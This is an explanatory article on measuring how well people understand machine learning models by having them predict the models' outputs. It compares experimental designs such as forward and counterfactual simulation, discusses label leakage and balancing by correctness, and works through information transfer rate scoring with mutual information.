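# Measuring how well people understand a machine learning model by how well they replicate its outputs

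## Predicting a model's output as a test of understanding it

One way to measure how well people understand a machine learning model is to see how closely they can reproduce its outputs. A person receives an input, such as a text or a photograph, and gives an answer. The experimenter compares the answer with the model's output for that input, and sometimes also records how long the person took. Researchers use these tests mostly to compare ways of explaining a model. If people match the outputs more often, or faster, when shown a certain explanation, that is some evidence that the explanation works.

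Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, ran a timed test of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one trial, the worker clicks a button to start a timer and see a favorable review of a comedy film, with three words highlighted in yellow. The worker labels the review "negative" or "positive", and the experimenters compare that choice with a machine learning model's classification of the same review.

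The worker saw no sign of the program. The instructions asked for the sentiment of the review, so the worker was trying to judge the review correctly, and any match with the program was incidental. Other experimenters tell people about the model and ask them to predict its output. In both cases the basic score is agreement, the share of items on which a person's answer equals the model's output.

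### Classifier, true label and explanation

The program in this trial is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes using a rule fitted to examples with known answers. Machine learning researchers call its output for an input a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. The task model is the model whose outputs people try to match. Here it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of text classifier. It has a weight for every word in its vocabulary. To classify a review, it adds up the weights of the review's words, scaled by how often each occurs and how distinctive it is, and outputs the class with the higher total. Schmidt and Biessmann fitted it to 25,000 reviews.

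The true label is the correct answer for an item. For the film reviews, it comes from the reviewer's rating out of ten. A review with fewer than five stars is negative, and one with more than six is positive. The task model's output matches the true label on about 87% of new reviews, so a worker who read well enough to always choose the true label would agree with the model just as often without knowing anything about it.

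An explanation is information given to people about why the task model produced an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use this to judge whether the prediction is reasonable. The explanation in the film-review trial is much less detailed, showing three words in yellow but not which way each one counts.

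Schmidt and Biessmann picked those words by two methods. One was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which comes from Ribeiro and colleagues and needs no access to the task model's internals. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the task model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The small model is a local linear approximation, so it imitates the task model around this one review but may be badly wrong elsewhere. LIME highlights the words with the largest coefficients. The experiment used 2,500 altered copies per text and kept three words.

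The other method, COVAR, computes the covariance between each word's presence and the task model's output for a class, across all the texts in a test collection. The result is $a_k = X^\top \hat{y}_k$, where $X$ has a row for each text and a column for each word, and $\hat{y}_k$ holds the task model's predictions for class $k$. To explain one review, COVAR takes the class that the task model predicts, multiplies each word's entry in $a_k$ by that word's value in the review, and highlights the three words with the highest products.

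The simpler method of highlighting the words with the largest weights in the logistic regression can mislead, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first to cancel the heartbeat, so both sensors get equally large weights, although the second picks up none of the brain signal. If the heartbeat and brain signal are independent, the second sensor's covariance with the classifier's output is zero, so a method based on covariance would not highlight it.

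### Why researchers wanted a behavioural test

Explanations are supposed to improve a model's interpretability, but that term had no agreed definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers regularly called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, a definition that depends on what counts as "understandable". It also observed that most evaluations relied on the standard of "you'll know it when you see it".

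Researchers still disagree about what interpretability is. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as a feature of a model's form, independent of the data and of anyone's knowledge of the subject. *GFGE* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an observer can understand the parts of a model that matter for a given question. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. A test with people is at best indirect evidence of interpretability if it belongs to the model's form, but if it depends on an observer, it is hard to see how to measure it without such a test.

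Schmidt and Biessmann took the observer's perspective and cited the Turing test as their precedent. Turing wanted to discuss whether machines could be intelligent, but there was no universally accepted definition of intelligence, so he proposed a test whose results people could argue about instead.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well it helps them predict a model's output, though ratings are easier to collect than the results of a behavioural test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate explanations from 1 to 7 and then predict the model's output for an altered version of the same input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range is compatible with no relationship and, as they point out, with a modest one.

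In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier had labelled a curve. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the label. In one group, the heatmaps overlapped the correct region by only 55%. That group predicted correctly 52.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings also create a bad incentive. Lipton warned that explanation methods tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading accounts.

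The other easy option is to compute a score without human participants. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared this with a human test, using photographs of happy and angry faces with all but the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest hidden. The 62 participants recognised the emotion best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. When the experimenters measured the classifier's accuracy on the same masked photographs, they found no stable ranking of the methods. The study covers three methods and ten photographs. Participants named the emotion, not the classifier's output, so the results are more relevant to how useful an explanation is than to whether anyone understood the model.

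Baer and colleagues report results more favourable to computed scores, because their experiment let them set the correctness of the heatmaps exactly. Mean accuracy fell from 69% with fully correct heatmaps to 54% with heatmaps that were 70% correct, then barely changed when correctness dropped to 55%. So correctness matters to people up to a point, but a better score does not reliably improve their understanding.

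Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128 (0.7%) that tested their method with people. They looked for such tests only in papers whose title or abstract used terms like "user evaluation", so the true figure is probably higher, though they note that even a tenfold error would leave it at 7%. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who claims a system is intelligible should state a testable hypothesis about particular people and their goals, then run an experiment to check it.

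### Simulatability and the simulation tasks

The idea of using prediction as the test goes back to a stricter notion, simulatability. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective. He also noted that simulatability can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for a single prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of branches even though any one input follows a short path through them.

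Nobody could hold the film-review classifier's whole table of weights in mind, but a patient person with the table could calculate its output for a single short review by hand, using at most a couple of hundred multiplications and additions. On Lipton's account, a linear model is therefore not automatically interpretable, and a large one may be less interpretable than a compact neural network. Researchers still use Lipton's definition. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it by limiting the depth of decision trees.

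The Mechanical Turk workers see only a review and three words highlighted in yellow, not the model's weights, so they cannot work through its calculation. By the time of Hase and Bansal, "simulatability" no longer required this and meant the degree to which a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. This looser definition makes simulatability measurable for models of any size, but it also counts people who predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the model.

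Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the behavioural version its place among other kinds of evidence. They distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. It is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Laypeople can take part, so experiments can be larger.
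- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a proxy such as the number of features in a model. They thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy.

Simulation tests belong at the human-grounded level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described two. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what to change in the input to get a different output. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. This is easier to run at scale because participants don't have to invent an edit. From here on, "counterfactual simulation" means Hase and Bansal's version.

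### The propositions behind the timed test

Schmidt and Biessmann based their measure on three propositions. Proposition 1 is that the quality of an explanation method should be independent of the task and the model. They conclude from it that researchers should keep both fixed while comparing explanations. The proposition is doubtful as a description of how explanation methods behave, and Schmidt and Biessmann themselves say that results usually depend on the task and the model. In Hase and Bansal's tests, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points on tables of personal data and by 1 point on film reviews, although the margin of error on the film-review figure was nearly ten points either way.

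Schmidt and Biessmann propose that a measure of quality should capture intuitive understanding (Proposition 2), and that faster and more accurate decisions indicate such understanding (Proposition 3). Everything else depends on Proposition 3, an assumption that their experiment uses but does not test. They credit earlier user studies, by Huysmans and colleagues in 2011 and Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2016, with measuring how quickly and correctly people could replicate a model's decisions. Those studies used skilled participants and fairly complex explanations. Schmidt and Biessmann tested laypeople online and combined speed and accuracy into a single rate, in bits per second.

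Anyone who treats that rate as a measure of understanding, and then derives a measure of trust from it, is accepting three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The good reader who matches 87% of outputs is one reason to doubt that replication measures understanding of the model. A study by Baer and colleagues gives another. Its participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject, because the curves were artificial. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have grasped it but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning much about the classifier.

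**Speed adds information to accuracy.** A quick correct answer may come from someone who sees at once what the model responds to, or equally from someone who glanced at three words highlighted in yellow and skipped the review. The value of speed also depends on the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside, where an explanation has to work within moments, with scientific work, where a person may be willing to spend hours on one.

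Schmidt and Biessmann use replication to measure trust, reasoning that people who trust a model too much will follow it even where it is wrong, so their answers will match its outputs more closely than the true labels. But trust has several meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, and Lipton adds a willingness to hand over control. It is hard to see how the Mechanical Turk workers could have trusted the classifier in any of these senses, since they did not know it was there. The words highlighted in yellow may well have swayed them, but people can be swayed by a highlight without trusting the model behind it.

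## Choosing what people predict and what they are shown

A person can score well on a replication test without understanding the task model. The simplest way is to solve the task themselves, which works if the model is usually right. They can also guess the model's most common output, or read the output off the explanation if the explanation reveals it. Experimenters have tried several designs, which differ mainly in how many of these shortcuts they allow.

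### Labelling without being told of a model

In the film-review experiment, Schmidt and Biessmann never mentioned a model to participants and asked them to label the reviews themselves. Someone who labelled every review correctly would agree with their classifier on 87% of reviews, because the classifier gets 87% right.

Real workers make mistakes. Suppose that there are two classes, that the model is right on a share $p$ of items, and that a worker is right on a share $q$, with mistakes unrelated to the model's. Their agreement is

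$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term covers the items that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong, where their answers match because there is only one wrong answer. With $p = 0.87$, a worker who is right 80% of the time agrees with the model on 72% of items, and one who is right 90% of the time agrees on 80%. So if yellow highlights help people read reviews more accurately, agreement with the model goes up even if nobody has learned anything about it.

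This design measures how far an explanation moves people's own judgements towards the model's outputs, but it is a weak test of what they know about the model. The measurement is useful to anyone who wants to help labellers or worries about swaying them. It also takes little extra work, since the test can run in the background of ordinary labelling.

The standard remedy is to pick test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. Then $p = 0.5$ and $A = 0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$, whatever the value of $q$. On such a test, the perfect labeller's agreement falls from 87% to 50%, the same as a coin toss. (Conditional mutual information, which measures what people's answers reveal about the outputs once the true labels are known, tackles the same problem in the scoring.)

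Balancing the test fully prevents people from scoring above chance by giving their own answers only if they are equally accurate on both halves. They will often be less accurate on the items the model gets wrong, because a sarcastic review that the classifier misclassifies may mislead people too. Someone who is right on 90% of the items the model gets right, and on 60% of those it gets wrong, would agree with it on 65% of a balanced test. Experimenters therefore still need to measure how well people predict the model's outputs without explanations.

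### Predicting with the explanation in view

The alternative is forward simulation, which means telling people about the model and asking them to predict its output. People still tend to start from their own answer. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed participants 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each. One was always the true label, but the classifier had chosen the other for 59 of the photographs. The 41 participants who saw no explanation picked the true label in 73% of trials, although the classifier had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs.

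Another 46 participants also saw heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the classifier. The heatmaps raised agreement by about 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. Yang and colleagues think that people expect the AI to decide as they would, and revise that expectation when the heatmap differs from the one they would have drawn. That would explain why the heatmaps helped most when the classifier was wrong.

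People can also match many of a model's outputs by always guessing the most common one, so a coin toss is often the wrong baseline. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict the outputs of a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Always guessing the model's most common answer to that question would have matched 31% of its outputs. Workers who got no feedback during practice matched 21%, and those who saw the model's answer after each guess matched 51%.

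So the workers with feedback had learned more than the common answer, but some of their 30-point advantage probably came from knowing that answer. They improved considerably on questions like the one about rain, where the model often outputs "no" regardless of the photograph. Knowing this is limited knowledge of the model, because a worker can have it without knowing what in a photograph changes the output. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried two kinds of heatmap and a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, and varied whether workers saw these during practice, during the test or both.

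The remaining shortcut is label leakage, which arises in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation because people see an explanation of the same output they must predict. Hase and Bansal objected that many explanation methods make this task trivial. LIME's full display, for example, includes a predicted probability for the class. Highlights alone can also leak the label. If all three yellow words are words of praise, people can guess "positive" without reading the rest of the review.

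Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated how often explanations written by people give away the answer. They trained a language model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It succeeded for about 85% of explanations for commonsense multiple-choice questions, and for about 97% of explanations of how one sentence bears on another. They care about whether an explanation adds anything beyond the answer, and don't regard leakage as a defect in itself, which seems reasonable because a good reason for an answer usually implies the answer.

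To find out, they sort the items into a group where the explanation alone is enough to predict the output ($k=1$) and a group where it isn't ($k=0$). Within each group of $n_k$ items, they compute the average gain from seeing the explanation:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k}\left(c_i^{\text{input+expl.}} - c_i^{\text{input}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

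Here $c_i$ is 1 if the person or program making the prediction gets item $i$ right with the information named, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the input-only result removes credit for outputs that anyone could guess from the input alone. Giving the groups equal weight stops the leaking explanations, which are usually the majority, from dominating the average. With human-written explanations of the sentence pairs, a language model predicted 98% of the answers, but the adjusted gain was only about 4 points.

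The method takes a lot of work with human participants, because it needs separate answers from the input, the explanation and both together, and a person's first answer to an item can influence their later ones. Three of the researchers did this for 600 items, which took 1,800 responses. Mechanical Turk workers also rated the quality of some of the explanations, and their ratings correlated most strongly with whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, which is another reason to distrust ratings. Using LLM simulators instead of people saves labour but introduces other leakage problems, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that such simulators can bypass the explanations altogether.

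Some studies deliberately test whether people can read the output off the explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants if-then rules about what food an alien likes in various circumstances, or what medicine it needs. Participants had to recommend something that followed from the rules, check a recommendation, or say whether a change in circumstances would affect it. Prior knowledge couldn't help them, because the aliens were fictional and each question concerned a new one. The experimenters wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from a trained model.

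A test like this measures how easily people can use a given form of explanation. Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts in the rules affected performance more than repeated terms did. The test is close to Lipton's strict notion of simulatability, in which a person steps through the calculation. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the calculation more than the quality of the explanation. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), forward prediction required more mental arithmetic than any other task, which made its results noisier.

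### Predicting after studying explained examples

Experimenters can prevent leakage by having people study examples with outputs and explanations, then predict the outputs for new items without explanations. The explanations can then help only if people have learned something from them that applies to new cases, which is much closer to what most people mean by understanding a model.

The largest experiment of this kind here is by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. Each went through three sessions, studying five images and then predicting the classifier's output for seven new ones. The score for an explanation method after $K$ training images is a ratio:

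$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{agreement after training with explanations}}{\text{agreement after training without them}}$$

In one task, the classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half the images, so knowing about dogs didn't help participants predict its outputs. By the last session, participants who had trained without explanations agreed with the classifier on 63% of images, while a separate group who had trained with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, agreed on 84%. But when the task was to predict how a classifier would label red foxes and kit foxes, none of the six heatmap methods helped participants.

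Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the important region is but not what about it matters. The location is enough if the region is snow, but if it is an ear, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to its width or its pointedness. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which fits this explanation, but three tasks are limited evidence for it.

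They also trained one group with heatmaps that marked conspicuous parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would make people pay closer attention. Compared with the group without explanations, this group did slightly worse on dogs and foxes and slightly better in a third task, on leaves, so attention alone probably doesn't account for the gains.

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to choose a task that people are bad at. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used two models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of reviews correctly, while the simpler model, a logistic regression, gets 88% right. By the formula above, someone who relied on their own judgement would agree with the logistic regression on about 58% of reviews, even without balancing.

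None of the explanations clearly helped people predict either model. For the logistic regression, participants who had seen its word weights during training predicted 54.5% of outputs correctly, against 53.1% for those who hadn't. But Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its output. On new reviews, those who had trained with the word weights lowered it by an average of 8.9 points, against 5.9 for the others. They had apparently learned something that the prediction task was too coarse to measure. Predicting an output requires a sense of how all the words in a review add up, but knowing a few influential words can be enough to lower the model's confidence.

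### Predicting the output for an altered input

In counterfactual simulation, people can see the explanation while they predict without it revealing the answer, because it explains the model's output for the original input, not the altered one. The test measures whether people know how the model's output changes near the original input. It suits explanations like LIME's, which describe the model only there, but someone could do well on it without knowing how the model behaves elsewhere.

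People can also just repeat the original output as their prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the altered inputs so that each had a 50% chance of leaving the output unchanged. Where experimenters don't control this, the score depends heavily on how they alter the inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) showed 28 participants GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with GPT-4's written explanation. When the follow-up only changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", participants were right 82% of the time before seeing any explanation. When it contradicted something the original question took for granted, they were right 36% of the time, well below chance.

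The effect of the explanations was tiny compared with that spread. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and uneven. The large rise in confidence seems worrying given the small gain in accuracy, although with 28 people neither figure is precise. The design is still used for language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare verbal accounts of which parts of the input mattered with reasons that the models write themselves.

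People may also learn to predict a model from its outputs alone. In the counterfactual task of *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, some participants ignored the explanations and still predicted a medical risk score successfully. They inferred from the training examples that, for instance, a faster pulse and moister skin meant a lower score. Without a baseline in which people saw examples but no explanations, an experimenter would have attributed these participants' success to the explanations.

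Researchers disagree about whether people should have to answer every item. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets people answer that the output for an altered input can't be inferred. It scores separately how widely an explanation applies and how often the predictions drawn from it are correct. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few easy cases would get a high score. Forced answers include guesses, which add noise, but they allow a fair comparison between narrow and broad explanations.

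### Estimating a number

If the model outputs a number, such as the apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people can estimate it, and the score is the average distance between their estimates and the model's outputs. Unlike right-or-wrong scoring, this has the advantage of treating a near miss as better than a wild guess. People can still take shortcuts, such as relying on what they know about real prices or giving a typical price every time. The experimenter can't balance right and wrong outputs as in classification, but can include items where the model's estimate is far from the true value.

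### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal combined four controls that, by their account, no earlier simulation test had used together. They kept explained examples separate from test items, measured people's accuracy before showing them explanations, required a prediction for every item, and balanced the items by whether the model was correct. Positive and negative outputs were also equally common, and half of each were wrong, so people could not score above 50% by giving the true label or by always guessing one class.

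The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different materials. In all, 39 tests produced 2,166 responses. The task models were two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with 83% accuracy.

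In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new items. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new items again. In the counterfactual test, the student predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the model's outputs for the original inputs. The result of each test is the change in accuracy from the first round of predictions to the second.

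Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as "if these words are present, the output will almost certainly stay the same". The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits, the last of which flipped the output. The prototype method showed a similar example from the training data. This method is a separate model that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, so its explanations apply to its own outputs and not to those of an existing network. A composite explanation combined all four.

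Before seeing explanations, students predicted 63% of outputs correctly on film reviews and 71% on the personal data. The table shows how their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward | Counterfactual |
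| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

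Only the two effects in bold are distinguishable from zero, and even those could be anywhere from a point or two to nearly 20 points. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one such result by chance even if no explanation had any effect, though this is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap. I would not put much weight on the ranking of the methods. The results also don't rule out the other explanations, since most of the margins of error allow for a gain of ten points or more.

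Students rated LIME and the composite highest on both kinds of data, although the composite's measured gain on the personal data was close to zero. The ratings did not predict success on that data either. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points in correct predictions, much the same as for film reviews.

### What the controls cost

Hiding the explanations during the test makes it partly a test of memory. The students could not look back at the 16 examples, and some said they struggled to retain what they had learned. An explanation might fail because it is hard to remember, even if it was clear when shown. Colin and colleagues let participants consult the training images during the test, and Arora and colleagues put one test item after every two training items. Neither change made the explanations helpful in the hardest cases, so memory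 is unlikely to be the whole reason for the many null results.

Testing the same person before and after seeing explanations cancels out differences between people. But the explanations always came in the second round, when students were seeing both the examples and the test items again. Colin and colleagues objected that practice could bias the results. The criticism is fair, because no group went through both rounds without explanations. Comparisons between methods are less affected, because students had the same practice whichever method they saw. Assigning different people to each condition avoids the problem but requires many more participants.

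Altered inputs can be very odd. Hase and Bansal altered film reviews by replacing up to five words with words of related meaning or use. One review called a film "simple in form but rich with human events", and the altered version read "simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model's output changed from positive to negative, which only 7 of 13 responses predicted. Anchor's rule for explaining the original output relied on the single word "bittersweet", which the alteration had removed, so the rule no longer applied. Hase and Bansal defend using such inputs by arguing that the model will still produce an output for them and people may want to know what it is. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether people understand how a model handles strange inputs, but results on them give little evidence of whether people can predict its output on reviews that someone might actually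 write.

Balancing a test by correctness also gives far more weight than everyday use does to cases where the model fails. A model that is right on more than 80% of ordinary items is right on only half of the test, and the students knew this. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, heatmaps raised agreement by an average of 8 points. They lowered it by 3 points when the classifier was right and raised it by 14 when the classifier was wrong. If those effects stayed the same but the classifier were right 87% of the time, the average effect would be $0.87 \times (-3) + 0.13 \times 14$, or slightly less than zero.

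Which average to use depends on the question. The 14 points are relevant to whether explanations reveal a model's mistakes, and the average over ordinary items is relevant to how well people will anticipate the model from day to day. Experimenters can report agreement separately for right and wrong outputs, so that readers can apply their own weights. This works only approximately, because people who know that half the outputs are wrong may predict differently from people who expect the model to be right.

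The choice of design depends on the question:

| Question | Design | Main precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do explanations move people's own answers towards the model's? | Labelling without being told of a model | Include a condition without explanations, and look separately at items the model gets wrong |
| Can people use this form of explanation? | Forward simulation with the explanation on the test item | Use unfamiliar subject matter, and check for label leakage |
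| Have people learned something that carries over to new cases? | Forward simulation after studying explained examples | Balance by model correctness, and let people look back at the examples |
| Do people know how a change to an input affects the output? | Counterfactual simulation | Make the output change half the time, and keep the altered inputs realistic |
| How closely can people anticipate a model that outputs numbers? | Estimating a numerical output | Compare with giving a typical value every time |

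## Combining speed and accuracy into an information transfer rate

Agreement is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how long people take, and on an unbalanced test someone can score well by always naming the most common class. Schmidt and Biessmann instead score people by an information transfer rate (ITR), in bits per second. This is the amount of information people's answers give about the task model's outputs, divided by the average time they take to answer.

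### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a variable $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}$$

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) describes entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out a value. A classifier that outputs "positive" and "negative" equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, because one question is enough to find out its output. If it outputs "positive" 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the output is more predictable. If it always outputs "positive", the entropy is zero.

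Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when we learn the other. With $X$ for people's answers and $Y$ for the task model's outputs, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the output that remains once we know the person's answer. In the sum, $p(x,y)$ is the share of items with answer $x$ and output $y$, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is the share we would expect if answers and outputs were independent. When the two shares are equal, the logarithm is zero and that pair adds nothing to the sum. Mutual information is never negative and can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

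The ITR divides it by the average response time $\bar t$:

$$\mathrm{ITR} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{\bar t}$$

### A worked example

Suppose a person labels 100 film reviews, half of which the task model classifies as positive. The person's labels match the model's on 80 reviews, and the mistakes are split equally between the two classes.

| | Model outputs "positive" | Model outputs "negative" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
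| Person answers "positive" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person answers "negative" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the answers were unrelated to the outputs, we would expect 25 reviews in each cell. The matching cells hold 1.6 times that number and the other two hold 0.4 times. The base-2 logarithms of 1.6 and 0.4 are 0.678 and −1.322. Weighting each by the share of reviews in its cell gives

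$$I = 2(0.4)(0.678) + 2(0.1)(-1.322) = 0.542 - 0.264 = 0.278 \text{ bits}$$

The other form of the definition gives the same result. Before we hear the person's answer, our uncertainty about the output is 1 bit. Afterwards we know the output with 80% confidence, which leaves 0.722 bits.

If the person takes 8 seconds per review, the ITR is $0.278/8 = 0.035$ bits per second. If highlighting words then raises agreement to 90% and cuts the time to 6 seconds, the mutual information rises to 0.531 bits and the ITR to 0.089 bits per second, about two and a half times as high. These values are realistic, since Schmidt and Biessmann measured rates from 0.020 to 0.197.

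For balanced outputs and evenly spread mistakes, agreement $a$ converts to bits by

$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This curve is very flat near chance. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.47, about sixteen times as much. An explanation will therefore look far more effective if it helps people who are already good at the task than if it helps beginners by the same number of percentage points.

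### What the bits capture and what they miss

Mutual information doesn't reward people for always naming the majority class. If the model outputs "positive" for 90% of reviews and a person always answers "positive", the person matches the model on 90% of reviews but scores zero bits, because the answer is the same whatever the model outputs.

The scale also depends on the number of classes. Schmidt and Biessmann ran a second task in which workers sorted books into nine categories. With nine equally common classes, the maximum is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits instead of 1. Someone who matches 80% of the outputs and spreads the mistakes evenly over the other eight classes scores 1.85 bits, compared with 0.278 for the same agreement with two classes. The higher score seems right, since guessing would match only 11% of outputs. But a higher rate on books than on film reviews isn't evidence that people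 understand the book classifier better.

The mix of outputs matters in the same way. Someone who replicates every output on a test with 90% positives scores 0.47 bits, less than the 0.53 bits for replicating 90% of the outputs on a balanced test. ITRs are comparable only between conditions that use the same outputs, or at least the same mix.

Mutual information gives consistently opposite answers the same full score as matching ones. Someone who answers "negative" whenever the model outputs "positive", and the reverse, scores 1 bit, because anyone who knew of the habit could recover every output from the answers. Timme and Lapish note the same limitation for brain cells, where mutual information can show that two cells are related but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. The person with opposite answers can evidently tell the two classes apart, and may just have mixed up the buttons,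 but has not replicated a single output. Reporting agreement alongside the bits is enough to reveal this.

People with equal agreement can also get different scores. Someone who answers "positive" for every review the model classifies as positive, and for 40% of those it classifies as negative, still has 80% agreement on a balanced test. But the mutual information is 0.396 bits, rather than the 0.278 bits for someone who errs equally often on both, because the model's output is always negative when this person answers "negative". Whether this person should score about 40% higher depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

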